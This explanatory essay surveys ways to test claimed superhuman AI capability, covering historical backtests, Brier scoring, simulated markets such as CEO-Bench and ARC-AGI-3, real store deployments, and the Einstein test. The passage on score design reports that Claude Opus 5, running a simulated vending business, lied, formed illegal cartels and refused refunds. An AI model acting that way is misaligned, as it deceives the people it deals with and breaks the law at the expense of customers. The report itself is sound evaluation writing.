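# Testing whether a superhuman AI is capable: historical data, simulation and real-world deployment

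## What a test of superhuman capability has to show

Researchers and companies test AI systems mostly with questions that people can already answer. A claim that a system surpasses every human needs other evidence, which can come from past events whose outcomes the examiner already knows, from simulations, or from real-world deployment. Advocates of these three methods disagree partly over facts about AI systems and partly over what such a test has to show.

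One example of a claim to superhuman capability is that an AI system would run a large company better than any living executive. The idea of a machine executive is old. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) recounts a lunch at Bell Labs in 1943 at which Alan Turing told Claude Shannon that he wanted only "a mediocre brain", something like the president of AT&T, which could take in facts about stocks and commodity prices and answer whether to buy or sell. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked in 2025 what would have to happen for an AI to do "a much, much better job" of running OpenAI than he does. The claim here goes further than either because it covers every living executive. In this example, the company is a chain of several hundred stores, and its chief executive sets prices, opens and closes stores, hires managers and decides whether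 to buy a rival.

### Three ways to test the claim

A historical test, or backtest, replays past decisions. The examiner picks a cutoff date, say January 2008, gathers what the chain's board could have known by then, and asks the system what the chain should do. The system should see nothing from after that date. The examiner then compares the answer with what happened. Ghosh (2026) built a small version of this test in *Frontier Autolab*, where language models (AI systems that learn from text and produce it) play every role in a technology firm that starts in 1990. In each era, three departments write memos from a dated briefing, a critic attacks the memos, and a board decides what the firm should become. A judge then reveals what happened in the following years and scores the decision on five criteria, including timing. Six of the nine eras have a real history to score the decision against.

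A simulator is an artificial environment that computes the consequences of each action the system takes. For the store chain, programmers would write rules for how shoppers respond to a price rise and how rivals respond to a new store. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) does this for a fictional software company called NovaMind. The AI system starts with no customers and $1 million in cash, and it has 500 simulated days and 34 software tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with business clients. Each simulated customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum that customer accepts at the price. The system has to infer these hidden minimums from sales data and complaints. Its score is the cash it holds on the last day.

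The remaining route is a deployment test, in which the system acts in the real world and its actions change what happens. The company would hand its chief executive's job to the AI. The nearest existing examples are very small. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let a version of Claude run a shop in its office lunchroom. It reports that the shop lost money and that staff talked the system into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Its partner, the start-up Andon Labs, later rented a store in San Francisco. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Luna a debit card, three human employees and a single instruction to turn the money into a profitable business, and Luna was down $62,000 after about four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 remained after five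 months. The two figures conflict, but neither account reports a profit.

The company Skyfall may soon test an AI chief executive on an existing business. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* describes its plan to buy a small software business for up to $1 million, put the AI in charge and double the revenue in six months.

### Terms

Capability means what a system can achieve when it tries, which can easily differ from what it does in one test. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times through the same 500 days, and even the strongest models did not make money consistently. A model that goes bankrupt once may still be able to run NovaMind, and one good run doesn't show that it can do so reliably.

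Part of the gap between capability and result comes from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model might choose a sensible price and still lose money because its order never goes through. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight language models ran competing companies for 500 simulated days under the same harness, so better tools can't explain why one model beat another. Results still depended on how reliably each model interacted with the software, as well as on its business decisions. Any claim about an AI executive therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and should name that harness.

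A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best human experts. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, sets a higher bar and reserves the word for systems "far better than the top humans". A test of either standard needs a human baseline, meaning the score that people get on the same task under comparable conditions, and it matters which people are chosen. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, compared language models with the past results of 249 business students on a business-school teaching simulation. Chen and colleagues compared language models with a simple program that follows fixed rules, and no model matched it. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) has no human baseline yet and lists one, drawn from business students or practising executives, as future work. None of these comparisons includes the best living executives, so no score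 on them could confirm the claim about the store chain.

Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome that an examiner scores a response against. For a forecast of next year's sales, it is the actual sales figure for that year. Ground truth is much harder to identify for a question such as whether a company should buy its rival, and harder still if the system's answer is better than any the graders could have produced.

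General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Running a company is only one task, although its breadth makes it an appealing proxy for general intelligence. Theorists disagree about whether success at it would show any more general ability.

### Did it work here, would it work elsewhere, and why?

Suppose the chain's profit doubles in the AI's first two years. People who hear this are likely to treat three questions as one: whether the system did well at this chain, whether it would do well elsewhere, and whether a general ability caused the result. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the others, and research methodology has a separate name for what each requires.

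Internal validity concerns what caused the result at hand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments that give AI help to some participants and withhold it from others, phrases the question as "Did AI access cause the difference?" The chain's profit might have doubled because a competitor collapsed, or because warehouses that the previous chief executive ordered had opened. People may also have corrected the system's mistakes. One of Luna's employees told the New York Times, according to Entrepreneur, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." etailment reports that Andon Labs also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. The store's accounts reflect the work of both Luna and the people around it, so nobody can tell from them how much Luna contributed.

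*CEO Arena* shows how an examiner can estimate that share when a market can be run twice. The experimenters replaced one company's AI with a rule-following program in the same seat and market, then reran the 500 days. The difference between the two runs is a fairer measure of the AI's contribution than the company's final balance, because a lucky seat helps both the AI and the program.

External validity is the extent to which a result would hold in other settings. An AI that ran the store chain well might fail at a shipping line, or at the same chain if a recession began the next quarter. The second failure is plausible, because in an experiment with a simulated car industry, described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), AI models did better than human participants on profit and market share but faltered when events were unpredictable. The usual remedy is to make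 the test more varied. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* proposes adding more companies, longer decision horizons, and versions for sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the trait its makers say it measures. The concept comes from psychology, where, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains, examiners wanted to test for things like personality that nobody can verify directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with formalizing it. Being good at running companies is also a trait that nobody can verify directly. An examiner can count profit, but making a profit need not be the same as being good at running companies.

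Allen and McDonald's results show how much a test's outcome can depend on the choice of score. In their simulation, the player runs a battery maker for eight periods and divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. Their score combines total profit, total revenue and the revenue from the new technology at the end. Several of the newest models they tested, including GPT-5, earned high profits by concentrating on the old technology but finished below the business students' average on the combined score. The same decisions would have looked much better if judged on profit alone.

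A score can also leave out how the system behaved. Andon Labs runs a simulated vending-machine business as a test, and Gizmodo quotes its finding that Claude Opus 5 made more money there than any other model but also lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. If "running a company better than any executive" includes staying within the law, the money total measures only part of it. The store chain's profit is an even less direct measure of general intelligence, if that is what the examiner wants to establish.

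### Predicting an event and acting to change it

Much of the evidence about AI and business concerns prediction. Csaszar and colleagues had language models rank 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The models judged the projects two at a time, with 870 comparisons for each full ranking. When fundraising closed, the researchers compared the rankings with the money each project had raised. The best model put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster among 346 managers and three trained investors. This is a prospective test, meaning a test on real events that have not yet happened when the system answers. The forecasters did not influence the fundraising, so one outcome per project was enough to score every person and model.

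If a chief executive closes forty stores, the chain's accounts will show what happened afterwards, but not the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had the stores stayed open. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) gives a real case. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs and let an AI voice bot take the calls. Its staff union then reported that more calls were coming in, and in August the bank reversed the decision. The bank could count the calls it received, but it had no record of how many it would have received without the bot. The bot's effect on call volume is the difference between the two.

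The three routes differ most in whether they show the outcomes of actions that weren't taken. The historical record contains only the outcome of the action the company took. A simulator can compute an outcome for any action its rules cover. Siddiqui and Perera replay every plan on the same sequence of simulated calls, so that two plans differ only in what the manager chose. Deployment in a real company produces a true outcome for whatever the AI decides to do, but doesn't show what would have happened if it had decided otherwise.

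Some evidence suggests that predicting and acting are separate skills in AI systems. Siddiqui and Perera had ten language models manage simulated bank call centres, then forecast the effects of the same list of changes. On average each model got the direction of every effect right, but all of them overstated the size of several. They forecast about five times as many extra repeat calls from an AI voice agent as the simulation produced. The best planners were not always the best forecasters. Ghosh found a related gap in his historical firm. In all 24 eras that he could score against history, a model judge rated the firm higher for recognising the coming technology than for choosing what to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of ten. In 1996, a memo identified the ranking of search results by clicks, but the board chose to build an exchange for business documents. Ghosh's evidence is weaker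 because it comes from four runs in which the same model played both the firm and the judge. Still, the claim about the store chain is about acting, so a good forecasting score supports it only indirectly.

For the store chain, the routes compare as follows.

| Route | Fixed | Made up | At risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical test | The record of what the chain did and what followed | The briefing, which the examiner selects; any verdict on an action that the chain never took | Nothing outside the test |
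| Simulated market | The simulator's rules and, if the examiner chooses, the same run of chance events for every system | The shoppers, the rivals and the effect of each action | Pretend money |
| Real company | The starting position; the market keeps moving and nobody can rerun it | Nothing in the outcome itself; only the estimate of how another executive would have done | Real money, jobs, customers and the company's legal standing |

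## The case for testing against the historical record

In a historical test, the examiner can score the system against real events without waiting for the outcome. Simulation and real-world deployment each lack one of these advantages. If the system is setting prices, for example, a simulated market produces results at once, but its programmers invented the shoppers. Testing the system in a real store avoids that problem, but the examiner may wait years to learn whether a new pricing policy worked.

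Speed matters because one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. When Csaszar and colleagues had models rank Kickstarter projects, they had to wait for the fundraising to close before they could score the rankings. An examiner who used projects from 2015 could score every ranking the same afternoon, then test thousands more. Old cases also include events that are too rare to wait for. An executive might live through two or three severe recessions in a career, but a backtest can test the same AI system on decisions from 1929, 1973 and 2008 within an hour.

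The historical record often provides a human baseline too. Economists and banks published forecasts in January 2008 with their reputations and money at stake, and an examiner can score those forecasts by the same rule as the system's. This is closer to a comparison with the best human experts than any experiment on student volunteers. The examiner has to choose the experts by their track record before 2008, because choosing those who were right about 2008 would reward luck.

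Finally, mistakes in a backtest hurt nobody. If a system gives terrible advice about January 2008, the examiner loses only some computing time. In deployment, the Commonwealth Bank's voice bot put jobs at risk, and Luna's store lost money.

Testing against the historical record works best for forecasts, since the record can't show what an untried action would have done. The test also depends on keeping the outcome from the system.

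### A forecasting backtest, step by step

The examiner chooses the cutoff date, say 31 January 2008, and writes questions about what happened next. Each question should have an answer that anyone can look up, as "Will the US unemployment rate be above 8% in December 2009?" does. Vaguer questions, such as whether the economy will do badly, leave room for argument. The examiner should also ask about plenty of things that might have happened but didn't, because otherwise a system could score well by predicting disaster every time.

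The system may read newspapers, company reports and government statistics from before the cutoff. The statistics should be the figures that agencies published at the time, because agencies often revise them later.

The system then answers each question with a probability, which is more informative than a yes or no. A forecaster who gave unemployment above 8% a 40% chance understood more about 2008 than one who gave it 2%, though both would have answered no. The examiner saves the probability, looks up the outcome and computes a score.

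### The Brier score

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The examiner writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts it from the probability, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squared errors over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

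This example uses three real outcomes and two invented forecasters, an AI system and a human analyst, both forecasting on 31 January 2008. The last column is the analyst's squared error minus the system's, so a positive number means the system did better.

| Question | Outcome | System | Squared error | Analyst | Squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will US unemployment be above 8% in December 2009? | Yes (1) | 30% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.64 | +0.15 |
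| Will oil cost more than $100 a barrel at the end of 2008? | No (0) | 40% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Will the Federal Reserve's target interest rate be higher at the end of 2008 than in January? | No (0) | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Average | | | 0.22 | | 0.26 | +0.04 |

The system wins, but mostly because of one question, and neither forecaster did much better or worse than someone who answered 50% throughout.

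Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p but reports q. Their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is smallest when q equals p, so reporting any other probability makes the expected score worse.

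### How many questions separate two forecasters?

Three questions are too few to show that the system is better than the analyst. The examiner uses the differences in the last column to work out how many are needed. Both forecasters answer the same questions, so a hard question worsens both scores, and its effect partly cancels out in the difference.

Suppose the average difference is 0.01 in the system's favour, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, meaning that they typically lie about 0.1 away from their average. With n questions, the uncertainty in the average (its standard error) is 0.1/√n, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The interval excludes zero when

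1.96 × 0.1/√n < 0.01, which gives n > (1.96 × 0.1/0.01)² = 19.6² ≈ 384.

About 384 questions are therefore enough to tell the two forecasters apart at 95% confidence. If the lead were half as large, the examiner would need four times as many, or about 1,537.

This figure is a little optimistic. If the system's true lead is 0.01, the lead measured in any one test will fall above or below that by chance, so a test with 384 questions would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly 785 questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and the three in the example aren't. The 2008 financial crisis drove unemployment up and pushed both oil prices and interest rates down, so 384 questions about that one year would provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. An examiner should spread the questions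 over many years and subjects, which is easy with the historical record but would be extremely slow with questions about the future.

### The Einstein test

A system could win at this kind of forecasting without having an original idea. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a historical test of originality at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, he would train an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis said a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

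Hassabis's reasons start from his definition of AGI, which he says "has never changed", as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* also reports. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. Einstein was human, so a system that can't do what Einstein did isn't AGI by this definition. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that when asked whether current systems match human intelligence, Hassabis answered, "I don't think we are there yet". The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi gives two of the shortcomings he had in mind. Systems can plan over the short term but not the long term, and they win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary maths. He called this unevenness "jaggedness" and said that a true general intelligence shouldn't have it. General relativity took Einstein about eight years, so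 rediscovering it would at least require the sustained work that Hassabis finds missing in current systems.

Elon Musk reportedly objected that the Einstein test sets the bar at superintelligence. He has a point, since almost nobody alive in 1911 could have found general relativity, and nobody concludes that those people lacked general intelligence. Hassabis can reply that he means the abilities of humans as a species, including the rarest ones. The disagreement is partly about what "general intelligence" means, but it affects how to interpret a failure, because a system that failed the test could still be as generally intelligent as most people.

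The test also differs statistically from a forecasting backtest because it consists of one question. Guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so a backtest needs hundreds of them. Nobody arrives at the field equations of general relativity by guessing, so one success would be strong evidence, provided the answer had not leaked to the model. One failure would be much weaker evidence, because it might come from a poor prompt, too little computing time or a badly trained model.

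### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have begun to build the kind of model that the Einstein test needs. One example is Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, which Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) cite in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* as a recent attempt at the 1911 test. They describe the task as removing general relativity from the training data, giving the system pre-relativity observations and some consistency constraints, and checking whether it invents principles like Einstein's. The constraints help the system, and Hassabis did not mention them in New Delhi.

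Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model of this type, which they call a "vintage" language model. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States. They mention Hassabis's question as a motivation but report no attempt to answer it. Machina Mirabilis isn't the test as Hassabis stated it, and neither is talkie, which couldn't take that test because its training text runs fifteen years past general relativity and it could have read about the theory.

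Levine and colleagues tested how well talkie handles material from after 1930. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and measured how surprising each text was to the model. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also gave vintage models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models performed far worse than equivalent models trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the function to decode it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

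That is far short of general relativity, and the reason may have little to do with originality. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, even after the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. They suspect that bad scans partly explain the gap. In their experiments, a model trained on old texts transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

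Better filtering can't fix the Einstein test's shortage of text. The strongest AI systems learned from far more text than existed in 1911. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An earlier cutoff would leave less. If such a model failed to find general relativity, Hassabis's critics and supporters could both say that a stronger one might have succeeded, and nobody could build it from the same text.

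### Disguised discoveries and recent ones

Another approach is to keep the modern model and disguise the discovery. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *AInstein*. The test has since changed considerably, but they originally removed the technical vocabulary from landmark discoveries and presented each one to the model as a conceptual puzzle. A model that merely remembers the discovery should have trouble recognising it.

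The current version uses 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. One language model reads a paper's abstract and describes the problem without the solution. Another model, which sees only that description, proposes a method. A critic based on the same model reviews the draft up to 20 times, and a second critic then accepts or rejects it. Most problems take far fewer rounds, with a median of five or six model calls, so the researchers could run more than a thousand cases.

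Mishra and colleagues count a proposal as a success if a judge model rates it both feasible and a real solution to the problem. They count a successful proposal as a rediscovery if it also matches what the human researchers did. The best solver, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on more than 70% of problems but rediscovered the published method at most 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models are solving problems rather than reciting answers.

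The success rate deserves some suspicion. Nobody built or ran the proposed methods, so "feasible" means feasible on paper. The rate also depends heavily on the judge. When Mishra and colleagues replaced their judge with another model, Qwen3-235B, the success rate rose from 74% to 84% for the best solver and from 44% to 67% for another. The rediscovery rates hardly moved, going from 19% to 18% for the best solver and staying at about 8% for the other. Comparing a proposal with a published answer leaves much less room for opinion than deciding whether a new idea would work, which is one of the main attractions of the historical record. But a test that counted only rediscoveries would mark down every good idea that differed from the historical one.

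Mishra and colleagues also asked 20 AI researchers to compare the models' proposals with published solutions, without knowing which was which, on problems submitted to the following year's conference. Leaving out ties, the researchers thought the models' proposals solved the problem better in 73.5% of comparisons. But they often disagreed with each other, and they were judging ideas rather than results.

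The individual cases are perhaps more informative than the averages. On a problem about storing hierarchical information, two models independently proposed the published paper's central idea, extending a known type of memory network to curved, "hyperbolic" space. On a problem about making AI agents run faster, the published solution borrowed a trick from computer processors, which start work on likely next steps before it is clear whether those steps will be needed. The models suggested ordinary software improvements instead. Mishra and colleagues repeatedly found that models did well with familiar methods and badly when the solution came from a different field. These were open models from 2025, so newer systems may do better.

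Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, would use discoveries too new for the model to have read about, so they wouldn't need to be disguised. In *The Einstein AI model*, he describes himself as an excellent student who became "a pretty average, underwhelming, mediocre researcher" because he could answer questions but couldn't find new ones. He thinks AI systems have the same weakness, and that tests made of hard questions with known answers can't detect it. He suggests taking a recent discovery, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", and seeing whether the model begins to ask the right questions about it.

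Wolf's version lets the examiner test a current model at full strength, which the 1911 test does not, but there would be very few cases. Wolf estimates that paradigm shifts happen perhaps once or twice a year, so a model whose training ended twelve months ago could be tested on only one or two. It can also take decades to learn which discoveries count as paradigm shifts. Wolf's example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about for about 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes.

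### Could a language model make Einstein's leap?

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that a language model would fail the Einstein test because it would not invent general relativity even if given everything Einstein knew. Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, and says that Hassabis's remark about invention as the highest form of creativity helped prompt the paper.

Zahavy's argument relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as in proving a theorem. Induction finds a rule that fits many observations. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but tries to show that neither kind of inference could have produced general relativity.

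He says induction fails because there was almost nothing to learn from. A language model improves by reducing its prediction errors, and in 1911 Newton's theory of gravity made almost none. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed (its inertial mass) equals the mass that gravity acts on, which is why heavy and light objects fall at the same speed. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system looking for the simplest fix would probably have kept Vulcan. Much of the evidence for Einstein's theory, such as the bending of starlight by the sun, came after he published it.

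Deduction fails because it needs premises, and Einstein had to invent them. The most important came to him in 1907, when he realised that someone falling from a roof would not feel gravity. He later imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Anything the physicist let go of would seem to fall to the floor, just as it would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy believes that Einstein reached this conclusion by imagining physical sensations, and quotes his remark that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. A language model has only words, so Zahavy proposes giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds in which they can act and experiment, as Einstein did in his head.

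Zahavy concedes that a modern language model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected equations very close to the right ones because they wrongly believed that these contradicted Newton's law for weak gravity. If a model could derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, the cutoff date is important, because training data up to 1911 could already include one of them, the equivalence principle.

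Zahavy's argument shows how Einstein found the theory, but not that there is no other way to find it. The equality of the two kinds of mass was a published but unexplained coincidence in Newton's physics. A system that searched the literature for such coincidences might have picked it out without imagining a fall from a roof. Zahavy also thinks that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and Maxwell's theory of light. He says that the puzzles in ARC, an AI benchmark, require an abductive leap because each gives only a few examples of a hidden rule, yet language models solve many of them. He answers that ARC leaves out the physical imagination that Einstein relied on, but that limits his claim to a particular kind of abduction, so "structurally incapable" looks too strong.

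Even the steps that Zahavy counts as deduction may be hard for a language model. He counts the idea of a field theory of gravity, modelled on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, as one of these steps, but expects language models to struggle to find it because nothing required a replacement for Newton's theory. AInstein suggests a second reason, because the models tested there did badly at carrying ideas from one field to another.

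Shalyt and colleagues agree that Einstein worked from principles rather than data, but they think the difficulty lies in the kind of discovery he made. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AI systems have contributed to the first two groups. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and other systems have found a formula for the concentration of dark matter. No AI has produced a new framework such as general relativity. They also think the field is moving away from that goal. Human physics progressed from predicting eclipses to Kepler's laws and then to Newton's and Einstein's theories, whereas AI research began with programs that searched for explicit equations and now puts most of its effort into models that predict accurately without explaining the phenomena.

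They don't think a lack of creativity is the cause. They cite an OpenAI model that disproved a famous geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two areas of mathematics, and Anthropic's model Fable, which found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another well-known problem. They also mention "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that went against centuries of expert intuition about Go. Wolf had already dismissed Move 37 as a brilliant answer to a question contained in the rules of Go, and his objection applies to the two conjectures as well, since people had formulated both. These results show that AI systems can find answers that surprise experts, but not that a system would have thought to ask Einstein's question.

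Shalyt and colleagues think models lack judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing. A computer can easily generate new ideas, but somebody has to decide which might be worth years of effort. Great physicists seem to have this judgment but rarely write down how they use it, so models have little to learn it from. Training may also discourage it by rewarding answers that sound reasonable to most people, while a revolutionary idea usually sounds wrong at first. Einstein held on to relativity for a decade. The writer Ian Leslie, who is sympathetic to Zahavy, makes a similar point about Michael Faraday, whose search for a unity between the forces of nature came partly from his Christian belief in an orderly creation.

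Researchers have started to backtest directly how well AI asks research questions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a trial in astronomy and finds that prompting a language model alone does not reliably produce good research problems. The paper limits this finding to one prompting strategy, one family of models and one science. It proposes having software search thousands of papers for conflicting claims and untested assumptions, and using the language model only to turn the results into questions. If that works better, a language model that failed the Einstein test on its own might pass it as part of such a system, and Zahavy's conclusion would then hold only for the model on its own.

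Shalyt and colleagues give another reason for such tests. Physicists have not found a successor to general relativity, and some suspect that no simple, testable theory remains to be found. If an AI made no breakthroughs today, it might be incapable, or its task might be impossible. Testing it on past discoveries can help distinguish these explanations, because those discoveries were certainly possible. If AI systems could rediscover old theories with the answers withheld but still found nothing new, there might be no such theory left to find.

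## The case for testing in simulated worlds

A backtest can use only problems that people have already faced, and the outcomes may be in an AI system's training data. A programmer can invent a simulated problem the week before the test, so that it appears in no training data. Simulation also lets the system act and adjust to the results. For example, it can cut prices in a simulated market, observe how shoppers respond, and revise its strategy. A system answering questions about January 2008 gets no such feedback, so it can't learn from its mistakes.

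The examiner can also rerun a simulation from the same starting point with one thing changed. In 2008, the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and we can't observe what would have happened if it had rescued the bank. In a simulated economy, the examiner could save the state of the world on the day before the failure, rescue the bank in one copy, and compare the two outcomes. Simulated failures also don't put real people out of work. When an AI system bankrupts NovaMind, the fictional software company in CEO-Bench, the examiner can restart the test.

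The comparison is only as good as the simulator's rules. Games are the cleanest kind of simulation because people know their rules exactly, whereas nobody knows the true rules of an economy.

### Games as tests

A game played on a computer is still the real game, so when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, its win showed real skill at Go. But a simulated car market only approximates a real one, so an AI that makes a fortune in the simulation might still fail in the real market.

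A game such as Go also needs no judge, because its rules determine who won. In AInstein, by contrast, the success rates depended heavily on which model judged the proposals. The best human players are easy to identify too, since they have competed against each other for years. It is therefore unusually easy to check a claim that a system is superhuman at Go.

But AlphaGo had practised Go intensively, and its skill at Go didn't make it good at anything else. An examiner who cares about broader ability needs games that the system has never played. One option is new releases. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, in which the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model's training data could still have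 included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire. A more thorough option is to build games that resemble no existing ones.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation took that option. It makes the ARC puzzles mentioned in Zahavy's argument about Einstein, and it set up a small game studio to build the third version of the test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test has 135 games, which the foundation calls environments. Each is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

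Players get no instructions on how to play. The AI learns from a short prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or what counts as winning. It has to press keys, watch what changes and work out the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

The developers tried to make outside knowledge useless. A player may need to understand that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". The developers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions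 combined. They then had software play at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that nobody could win the later levels by luck.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation keeps the other 110 secret. It made them harder, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public games. It uses 55 of the secret games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models and reserves the rest for a competition.

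### Scoring by efficiency

The foundation counts the AI's actions and compares them with a human baseline, so an AI can finish a level without getting a good score. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Squaring the ratio of human actions to AI actions penalizes wasted moves more heavily. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level instead of 50%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number.

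Suppose a game has five levels. An AI matches the human baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and third, and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.25/15 = 15%.

If only finishing counted, the same AI would get 6/15, or 40%. A further cap prevents excellent play on the early levels from making up for later levels the AI never finished. The overall score is the average across games.

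For the baseline, ten members of the public tried each game once at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation ranks the people who finished a level by how few actions they took and uses the upper median, which would be third place if five people finished. The baseline at release was stricter; The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes it as the second-best of the ten players.

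The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people finished every level of each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. The foundation didn't select its testers for skill at puzzles, so an AI that beats the human baseline has done better than a fairly good beginner, but not necessarily better than the best human experts.

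Even this baseline cost some money to collect. The foundation recorded 486 participants and paid each $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they solved. If each attended one session, the fees totaled about $56,000 to $68,000 before bonuses. Paying the studio's developers presumably cost much more.

### From under 1% to 62.7%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder. A revision of the paper in April put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%. Alberto reports later scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model on 24 July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of test.

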